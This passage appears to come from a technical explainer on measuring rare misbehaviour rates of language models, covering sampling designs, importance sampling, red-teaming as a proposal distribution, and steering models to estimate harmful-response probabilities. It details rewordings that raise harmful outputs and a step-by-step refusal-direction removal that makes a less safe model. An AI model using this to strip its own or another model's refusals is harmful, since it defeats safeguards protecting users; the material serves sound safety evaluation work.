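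The bell curve also fits badly when prompts almost always or almost never succeed. In tests on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, the models usually passed or failed all ten attempts at a task. A beta-binomial model, which allows many success probabilities to be near 0 or 1, fitted these results better. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that, when data are scarce, hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps are four times less sensitive to the amount of data than cluster bootstrap estimates. That result concerns common successes, so it is little evidence about failures so rare that a test might not contain any.

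A claim about the test prompts alone needs none of these corrections. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. For the fixed set of 1,000 toy prompts, only the within-prompt term contributes to the standard error, which is about 0.000095. A tester can validly report that figure for those prompts, but it does not measure the uncertainty about deployment.

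### More prompts or more samples?

If new prompts take no effort to obtain and the tester can sample $T$ responses in total, then $K = T/m$ and the variance is $(m\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/T$, which is smallest at $m = 1$. Spreading 100,000 responses over 100,000 toy prompts cuts the standard error from 0.00033 to 0.0001 and makes the naive formula correct.

Prompts do cost something if an expert has to write them. Let each prompt cost $c_p$ and each sample $c_s$. With a budget $C = K(c_p + mc_s)$, the variance becomes

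$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_p + mc_s)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number of samples per prompt:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_s}}$$

The number of samples should therefore grow only with the square root of the price of a prompt, and the size of the budget doesn't affect it. For the toy population, if a prompt costs as much as 100 samples, $m^*$ is about 30. The following designs all cost as much as 200,000 samples:

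| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 0.00071 |
| 10 | 1,818 | 0.00032 |
| 30 | 1,538 | 0.00029 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.00033 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 0.00074 |

Anything from 10 to 100 samples per prompt is nearly as good as the optimum, so a rough guess at the variances is enough.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same cost formula and reports both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompt templates and five runs per problem. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited repetition would have cut the variance by a factor of only 1.34 for the median model, narrowing its confidence interval by 14%. In the toy population the factor is about 10, because a single sample from a risky prompt usually shows no failure. Repetition therefore helps much more when risky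 prompts fail only occasionally than when each prompt nearly always gets the same result.

Measuring the two variances requires at least two samples per prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three, which works for programming problems but not for rare failures. In a pilot of 1,000 toy prompts with two samples each, the chance that the model fails twice on even one prompt is about 10%, so the pilot would usually show no sign that failures cluster. Testers of rare behaviors need more samples per prompt for at least some prompts.

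Responses need not be spread evenly across tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 responses per model between new tasks and repeats on a coding benchmark. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

### When many samples from one prompt are the point

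Deep sampling suits a different purpose, which is finding out what a persistent user could obtain. The gap that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, between one greedy response and 10,000 random ones to each of 313 harmful requests, was also large for their other four models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
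| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives shares of requests, not of responses. If each affected request had produced exactly one harmful response, Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would mean that only 0.0074% of its responses were harmful. The judge may also have flagged some harmless responses, since it had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request.

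The comparison changes both the number of responses and how the model picks tokens. Greedy decoding hides rare behavior at any sample size, because always picking the most probable token seldom produces behavior that would appear in 1% of sampled responses. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behavior and can turn within-question variance into between-question variance, which repeating each question can't reduce. A test of rare behavior should use the same temperature as the deployed model.

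The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B failed equally often on greedy responses, but with more than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had failed on more requests. A developer worried about users who retry should compare models at a fixed, realistic number of attempts, while one worried about ordinary traffic should use the same budget to test more prompts.

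### When the prompts themselves come in groups

Test writers often turn a few ideas into many prompts by rewording them. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without attempting a jailbreak. They then estimated how likely each prompt was to elicit a harmful response, using a method that needs far fewer samples than counting failures. For one request about spreading prejudice, the riskiest rewording raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

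These are the largest of 25 estimates, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording, and picking the largest also favors estimates that are too high by chance. But direct sampling confirmed the effect on a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully at least once to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the riskiest rewordings. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A test should therefore include several wordings of each request, because one wording doesn't reliably show how a model handles it.

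Rewordings are still not independent prompts, since they share a subject. With $S$ requests, $w$ wordings of each and $m$ samples per wording, the variance has three terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{request}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{Sw} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{Swm}$$

Suppose the toy population's risky queries all come from 2% of requests, and half the wordings of those requests are risky. A test of 1,000 prompts, made from 40 requests with 25 wordings each, has a standard error of 0.0011 when each prompt is sampled 100 times. That is larger than the rate being estimated, and compares with a standard error of 0.00033 for 1,000 unrelated prompts. The 40-request test also has a 45% chance of including none of the risky requests.

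Grouping also matters when checking predictions. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, so almost every prompt in the 70% had another wording of the same request in the 30%. Keeping all wordings of a request on the same side of the split would have made the test harder.

A template, meaning fixed text that surrounds every query, raises a similar problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives templates their own variance term, which shrinks with the number of templates but not with the number of queries. A test that puts 10,000 queries into one template therefore has a sample of one template. The effect can be small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy across four templates ranged only from 83.9%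 to 85.3%. Testers have to try several templates to learn how large the effect is in their own test.

For conversations and agents, the independent unit is usually the scenario. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define a scenario as a set of tools and a starting state. Within each scenario, an agent attempts several tasks, each several times. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating all 400 attempts as independent made the standard error 2.9 times too small. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a bootstrap that resamples scenarios first, then variations in the computer's setup, then individual attempts.

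The same problem arises with simulated users. If 50 invented users each hold 20 conversations of 30 turns, the test yields 30,000 responses but only 50 independent scenarios. Even within a scenario, the unit of observation is the conversation, not the turn, because later responses depend on earlier ones. And if one language model plays all 50 users, its habits affect every conversation. No standard error calculated from that test can include this effect, so the tester would have to repeat the test with other models playing the users to measure it.

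## Can testers seek out dangerous prompts and still report an unbiased rate?

When testers draw queries at random, the model handles almost all of them safely. Testers find failures much faster by concentrating on dangerous prompts, but the share of failures in such a test is far higher than the behavior rate. Importance sampling corrects for this difference. The tester draws queries from a proposal distribution $Q$, under which failures are common, and then scales each failure down according to how much rarer its query is in ordinary use than under $Q$. The same method works for responses to a fixed query, which Angell and colleagues sample from an altered model. The simplest version changes only how the queries are drawn.

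### Reweighting the failures

The importance weight of a query is $w(x) = D(x)/Q(x)$. If a query is a thousand times as common under the proposal as in ordinary traffic, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With $n$ queries, one response to each and labels $y_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,y_i$$

It is unbiased because the proposal's probabilities cancel:

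$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\,w(x)\,p(x)\,] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,p(x) = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x) = R$$

This requires $Q(x) > 0$ for every query that can both arrive and cause a failure. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{D(x)^2\,p(x)}{Q(x)} - R^2\right)$$

The fraction in the sum is large for queries that cause many failures in ordinary use but that the proposal rarely samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal proposal as $Q^*(x) = D(x)\,p(x)/R$. If every query elicits the behavior either always or never, each draw from $Q^*$ is a failure with weight $R$, so a single sample gives the exact rate. Testers can try to approximate $Q^*$, but they cannot construct it without already knowing $R$. When responses are random, a proposal proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{p(x)}$ has lower variance than $Q^*$. It gives a query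 that fails 1% of the time a tenth as many samples as an equally common query that always fails, whereas $Q^*$ would give it a hundredth as many.

Suppose the behavior rate is one in a million, and 10% of samples from the proposal are failures, all with the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵, and the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,n}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt n}$$

A relative error of 10% therefore takes 900 samples, about 90 of them failures, whereas naive sampling would need 100 million. The saving shrinks if the weights vary. For example, when the standard deviation of the failures' weights is three times their mean, the same precision takes 9,900 samples.

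### When the proposal misses some of the failures

Now suppose the one-in-a-million rate comes from two equally common kinds of failure. The proposal produces the first kind 10% of the time, as before, but the second only once in a billion samples, perhaps because it involves a language or subject the testers didn't think of. Each failure of the first kind has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶. In 900 samples, the testers find about 90 failures of the first kind and none of the second, so they estimate a rate of 0.5 per million, with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 per million, which excludes the true rate of 1 per million.

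The estimator is still unbiased, even though almost every tester gets half the correct rate. A failure of the second kind has a weight of 500. One turns up in about one in 1.1 million such tests, and the estimate then jumps to 56%. These rare, very high estimates bring the average over all tests up to the correct value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem "under-coverage". It also affects proposals over responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) found that reweighting was sometimes far off on coding tasks whose failures took several forms, because the altered model did not always reproduce them.

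The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size. For a rare-event estimate, the relevant version uses the weights of the failures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 y_i}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $k$ when $k$ failures have equal weights, and is much smaller when a few weights dominate. The estimated relative error is $\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}} - 1/n}$, so a low $n_{\text{eff}}$ indicates that the estimate depends on very few observations. For example, if one of 90 failures has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size drops from 90 to 3.5.

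In the example with two kinds of failure, however, the effective sample size is 90, the same as when the proposal covered everything. The formula uses only the weights of samples that the tester drew, and the missing failures have large weights because they are so unlikely to be drawn. Testers also commonly check that the weights of all the samples, including the harmless ones, average 1. This can reveal a proposal that misses a large part of ordinary traffic. But the missing failures make up only one query in two million, so leaving them out lowers the expected average from 1 to 0.9999995.

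Under-coverage is also a risk when testers use the same proposal before and after a fix. If developers train the model on the failures they found, they may remove the first kind entirely and leave the second unchanged. The estimate would fall from 0.5 per million to zero, but the true rate would fall only by half.

One partial remedy is a defensive mixture, which takes a fraction $\lambda$ of the samples from ordinary traffic:

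$$Q_\lambda(x) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(x) + \lambda\,D(x)$$

No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$. Kim and colleagues use such a mixture and credit it to Hesterberg (1995). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the largest weight is 10, and even with a terrible proposal the tester needs only about ten times as many samples as with naive sampling. The mixture prevents the worst outcomes but doesn't find the missing half. The second kind of failure now appears once in 20 million samples, so a test of 900 samples has about a one in 22,000 chance of including it.

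If the samples from ordinary traffic contain no failures of a kind the proposal missed, the rule of three gives a valid upper bound on the rate of such failures. But a bound as low as one in a million requires millions of ordinary queries, and importance sampling was supposed to avoid the need for so many.

Stratified sampling can lower that cost if the testers know something about where failures might hide. They divide the query distribution into groups, or strata, by language, subject or length, for example. They then estimate a rate $\hat R_h$ in each and combine the results using each stratum's share of traffic, $W_h$:

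$$\hat R = \sum_h W_h\,\hat R_h$$

Suppose all the failures of the second kind occur in one language that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The failure rate within that language is five in 10,000, so 6,000 queries in that language have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. Sampling from all traffic would require six million queries for the same chance. If the failures are spread evenly across the strata, though, stratifying doesn't make them easier to find.

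### Two methods of searching for prompts

Webb and colleagues studied low-probability estimation in computer vision in 2019. Wu and Hilton later formally stated the problem for language models and tested two ways of building a proposal automatically. In their experiments, the target behavior occurs when the model's most probable next token is a particular token $t$. An input $x$ is a sequence of $k$ tokens, each drawn independently from its own distribution $D_i$. The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. Both methods look for inputs that raise the target token's logit, $M_t(x)$.

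Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each input token separately:

1. Start with the original distributions and draw a batch of inputs.
2. For each input, calculate the gradient of the target's logit. This approximates how much the logit would change if any one token were swapped for another.
3. Average the gradients to get a score $s_i(v)$ for every possible token $v$ at every position $i$. Later batches update the scores through a moving average that favors recent results.
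4. Form the new proposal, which favors tokens with high scores:
$$Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right)$$
5. Draw the next batch from this proposal, calculate an importance-sampling estimate from it, and return to step 2.

The constant $T$ controls how strongly the proposal favors the target, with lower values favoring it more. The weights are easy to calculate because each is a product of the ratios $D_i/Q_i$. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate because only earlier batches shaped its proposal, and the final estimate is the average over all batches. But ITGIS treats positions as independent, so it can't represent combinations of tokens. For instance, if the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens match, adjusting each position separately won't reliably produce matching pairs.

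Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once:

$$Q(x) = \frac{D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. There is no direct way to draw from this distribution, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs:

1. Start from an ordinary input and choose one position at random.
2. Use the gradient at that position to propose a replacement token, favoring tokens that are common there and that should raise the target's logit.
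3. Accept or reject the change with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to $Q(x)$.
4. Discard the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and keep the inputs visited after that.

The weight $D(x)/Q(x)$ is $Z e^{-M_t(x)/T}$. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this weight upside down, although the formula in the text is right.) Since $Z$ is unknown, MHIS estimates it from the same inputs, and the final estimate becomes a ratio:

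$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_{j:\,M(x_j)=t} e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}$$

The numerator includes only inputs that produced the target. MHIS can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses, but it is only approximately unbiased because its estimate is a ratio of two averages, which has a small bias in any finite sample. Its walk can also stay in one region of inputs and never reach another.

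### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton tested both methods on three small transformers (the standard type of language model) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions: hexadecimal characters, capitalized Python names, Python code ending in a colon, Python code starting with "if", screaming in capital letters, random English words, random Spanish words, and a pattern that pairs letters with words. They developed and finalized the methods on the first four distributions before running the last four.

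To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the tokens in that range when there were fewer. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, which gives naive sampling a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million token at least once. MHIS made 50% more calls than that, using the extra ones for the early part of its walk. Both search methods also needed gradient calculations.

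The other two methods fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to rare outputs. They are Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) and a simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). Wu and Hilton scored every estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, this is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve, $ax^c + b$, leaving out each token in turn when fitting the curve that they applied to it. As a stand-in for naive sampling, they used the best possible constant guess. Average losses over the eight distributions were:

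| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both search methods beat QLD on average, QLD beat GLD, and GLD barely beat a constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the letter-and-word pattern but 2.19 on Spanish words, where both ITGIS and QLD did better.

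The best method was still imprecise. The paper also reports squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which rank the methods in the same order. On the four-layer model, MHIS's average squared error corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for the constant. The rarest targets are hard to score because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so the "true" probability estimated from those inputs has a relative error of almost 50%.

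Parulekar and Liu reran ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the same benchmark and object to the fitted curve because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Without the curve, ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and so returned zero, an extreme case of under-coverage. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It was the strongest of the three older methods on the two-layer model under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. The advantage of the search methods therefore depends partly on how the estimates are adjusted and scored.

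The search methods in the benchmark were also fairly simple. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, acknowledges that more advanced sampling techniques might have done better. ARC didn't implement them because it was more interested in methods that don't need to find a failure. In some cases no search could succeed. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into an unpredictable code, it would be infeasible to find an input that produces one particular code, but easy to estimate that code's probability by treating the outputs as random.

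The benchmark is also very different from the behaviors that worry developers. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are mostly strings of unrelated tokens, and the behavior is a single token chosen without randomness. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one specific token could block it. Real misbehavior usually takes many tokens, and the tokens in real queries depend on one another because the queries have grammar and meaning.

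### From red-teaming to a behavior rate

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for prompts that make a model misbehave. Its success rate is the average elicitation probability over the prompts the team tried, so it depends on the team's skill and aims as well as on the model. Suppose a team tries 1,000 different prompts, of which 300 each elicit misbehavior half the time and the rest never do. The team's success rate is 15%, however often those prompts occur in ordinary use. If each of the 300 arrives once in ten billion ordinary queries, together they add 1.5 in 100 million to the behavior rate. If each arrives once in ten million, they add 15 in a million, a thousand times as much. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated red-teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, where they say that it finds severe failures but its results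 lack a probabilistic interpretation.

Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if testers can compute the weights. That takes two probabilities for each prompt, one under the red team's process and one under the query distribution. A human red team can supply neither. A language model can supply both, because it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest letting a generative model define the input distribution. One language model, instructed or trained to write ordinary user queries, would serve as $D$, and another, trained to write dangerous ones, as $Q$. The weight then follows from

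$$\ln w(x) = \sum_{i} \bigl[\ln D(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \ln Q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\bigr]$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th.

Long prompts make this difficult because small differences at each token add up. If the terms in the sum vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3 after 100 tokens. If the weights are log-normal, the effective sample size is the number of failures divided by about 8,000 ($e^9$). The red-teaming model therefore has to stay close to the ordinary one, differing only in ways that make failures more likely.

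*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a way to train a red-teaming model that can move it toward $Q^*$. The model learns to write prompts that lead to a chosen response, and the training penalizes prompts to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability. With suitable settings, the best possible result is the distribution of ordinary prompts given that the response occurred, which equals $Q^*$ when the ordinary language model serves as $D$. The training was designed to find failures rather than measure their rate, but it suggests that a good red-teaming model could also be a good proposal.

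Such an estimate is only as realistic as the model that writes the ordinary queries, however many samples the testers take.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of long prompts by varying only a few details. They used math problem templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions, all equally likely. Their method first samples a batch of versions uniformly, then makes the details in those the model gets wrong more likely in the next batch. This worked because errors were concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template.

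The researchers measured that saving under favorable conditions. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures, and the rates they did estimate were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If the first batches contain no failures, the method continues to sample uniformly. Because the researchers had run every version of each problem, they could also check how often their confidence intervals contained the true rate, which testers of a real system couldn't do. They limited the comparison to settings where this coverage was close to the intended 99%.

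Eshra and colleagues construct a prompt distribution from scratch. They use the internal representations of a separate language model to turn a handful of random numbers into a sequence of tokens, and send the resulting text to the model under test. They raise the severity threshold in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the worst responses and generating variations on them. To estimate the overall rate, they multiply the shares of prompts that pass each stage. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of the first four thresholds and 30% of the last group pass the final one, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or three in 100,000. They applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often prompts led to extremely long responses, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. The method only works for behaviors that vary in severity, such as overly long responses.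 The estimates also depend on which model supplies the representations, and the researchers describe the estimates as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates in deployment.

Testers can also settle for a lower bound. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\ln R \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\ln p(x) + \ln \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

for any proposal whose queries can all arrive and all have some chance of failing. A proposal that misses half the failures makes this bound lower, but the bound remains true. Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at the nonprofit lab Transluce, announced a "variational lower bound" on a model's probability of misbehaving in June 2025. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, Transluce used its bound to guide red-teaming agents toward realistic prompts, and the agents found models encouraging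 self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming ones. A lower bound of this kind can show that a behavior is too common to accept, but it can't show that a behavior is rare enough.

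## How can a failure rate be measured on a prompt the model almost always handles well?

When the query is fixed, rare failures come from randomness in the model's sampling, so the tester can't find them by searching for dangerous prompts. The model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then, through an unlikely run of tokens, give a harmful answer. Importance sampling still works if the tester changes the model instead of the query.

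Angell and colleagues draw responses from a less safe version of the model, which fails often. They then reweight the failures as before, using the probabilities of responses instead of queries. If a response $o$ has probability $P(o \mid x)$ under the original and $Q(o \mid x)$ under the less safe version, the estimate from $k$ responses is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(o_i)\,B(o_i), \qquad w(o) = \frac{P(o \mid x)}{Q(o \mid x)}$$

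Suppose the original model opens with a compliant word once in 10,000 responses, and the less safe version does so half the time. Suppose also that after that opening both models behave identically and always comply. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 responses from the less safe version are harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000, with a relative error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million responses for the same precision.

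### Building the less safe version

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a "refusal direction" inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They do this at many layers and token positions, and use another 32 requests of each kind to pick the direction whose removal best stops refusals while changing little else.
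2. Remove part of that direction at every layer and token. If $r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation $h$ becomes $h - s\,(r \cdot h)\,r$. The strength $s$ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which removes the direction completely.
3. Pull the altered model back toward the original. At each token, the sampler mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the original a share $\lambda$. After $c$ tokens, it switches to the original model for the rest of the response.
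4. Choose $s$, $\lambda$ and $c$ by the cross-entropy method, described below.
5. Draw responses from the chosen version, let the judge label them, and compute the weighted average.

Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because a model that fails more often isn't always a better proposal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the variance into two parts, which can be written as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p(x)^2} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{(1-f) + v}{f}$$

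Here $f$ is the share of sampled responses that are failures, and $v$ is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. If 10% of responses are failures and their weights are equal, the fraction is 9. If stronger steering raises the share to 80% but gives the weights a standard deviation five times their mean, the fraction is 31.5. The tester then needs 3.5 times as many samples, even though failures are eight times as common among them.

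The ideal proposal would write harmful responses in the same proportions as the original model does. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest available match. The researchers first generate responses under randomly chosen settings, then score each candidate setting $\phi$ by

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(o_i)\,B(o_i)\,\ln Q_\phi(o_i \mid x)$$

and keep the setting with the lowest score. A setting scores well if it gives high probability to the harmful responses that the original model is most likely to write. Scoring another candidate takes no new responses, only a recalculation of the probabilities of those already drawn. Angell and colleagues did this on 10% of their queries and used the winning setting for all of them.

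The mixing in step 3 limits the weights only loosely because it applies at each token. A defensive mixture over whole samples would cap every weight at $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the original model's share, but mixing at each of the $c$ tokens before the switch raises the cap to $(1/\lambda)^c$. If the original model has a 50% share and the switch comes after 20 tokens, a single weight can in principle reach about a million.

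### What 10,000 ordinary responses can confirm

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment, comparing 1,000 weighted responses per request with 10,000 ordinary ones. Most of the weighted estimates were close to the reference values, and the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They report that 500 weighted responses are enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have only a 5% chance of including any failures. For every model, the tuned settings gave a smaller error than the untuned steering strengths they tried.

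They then tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but leading questions. Twenty invited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 20 invited hallucination, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent octopus. For these traits, they added a direction to the activations instead of removing one. A response counted as a failure if OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as those from ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

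The reference values limit how much these comparisons can show. At a true probability of one in 10,000, the reference value has a relative error of 100%. The comparisons also exclude every request whose reference value was zero. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests had produced a harmful response in 10,000 tries, so the comparison probably rests on about 56 of the 313. This filter can make a correct estimate look wrong. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in the reference sample, and if it does, the reference value is at least ten times too high.

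A reference sample of 10,000 responses is too small to check the paper's lowest estimates. For one request, the paper estimates Phi-4's probability of a harmful response as 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or five in a trillion. At that rate, it would take 200 billion responses on average to see one failure. If none of the 10,000 were harmful, that would show only that the probability is below about three in 10,000. The paper's tiny estimate means that Phi-4 is extraordinarily unlikely to write the particular harmful responses that the steered version wrote, but the model may be far more likely to fail in some other way that the steered version rarely produced.

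In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently and got much worse results. They put harmful requests from three categories to Llama-3.1-8B and averaged five runs of 1,024 responses each. The averages missed the reference rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% by 31%, 44% and 129% respectively. These failures weren't very rare, and ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would typically miss the true rates by only about 9%, 7% and 28%.

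The problem seems to be the proposal. In the first category, only 2.3% of its samples were harmful, slightly less than the original model's 2.6%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned version of the method, but it shows that the tuning can go wrong. Testers can catch this fault by checking whether the proposal fails more often than the original model.

Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of failure after drawing the samples. On a small model that writes children's stories, they lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The steered estimate's error grew from 3% to 58% because the proposal targeted only the most toxic stories. A developer who broadens a safety policy would need a new proposal, since the old samples include few of the newly forbidden responses.

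### Why the weights fail on long responses

Long responses cause the same trouble as long prompts, because the weight is a product with one factor for each token:

$$w(o) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})}{Q(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})}$$

Each factor averages 1 under the proposal. If its square averages $1+\varepsilon$ at every token, the square of the whole weight averages $(1+\varepsilon)^T$, and the number of samples needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion. If the factors typically differ from 1 by only 5%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0025, and the number of samples is multiplied by about 1.3 for a response of 100 tokens, 12 for 1,000 tokens and 70 billion for 10,000 tokens.

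The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning when developers train a model on responses from a slightly older version of itself. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the variance of whole-response weights as growing exponentially with length. Training methods often cap the weights or average them over the length of the response, which keeps training stable but would distort an estimated failure rate. Capping can only lower the estimate, because it shrinks the large weights that compensate for failures the proposal rarely produces.

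Switching back to the original model after the first $c$ tokens avoids the problem when those tokens determine the outcome. Every later factor is exactly 1, so only the first $c$ tokens affect the weight. This works for refusals, since a model that starts by complying often continues. It is less suitable for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, because what determines whether they misbehave may come thousands of tokens in. The weight has to cover the reasoning even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation, the factors from all the model's turns multiply, and the tester also needs a simulated user to write the replies. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but tested neither.

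The problem is even worse for agents, because a task of 300 actions with 100 tokens each involves 30,000 tokens. A tester could steer the model only around the risky action, leaving the factors for all other tokens at 1, but would have to know in advance where that action occurs.

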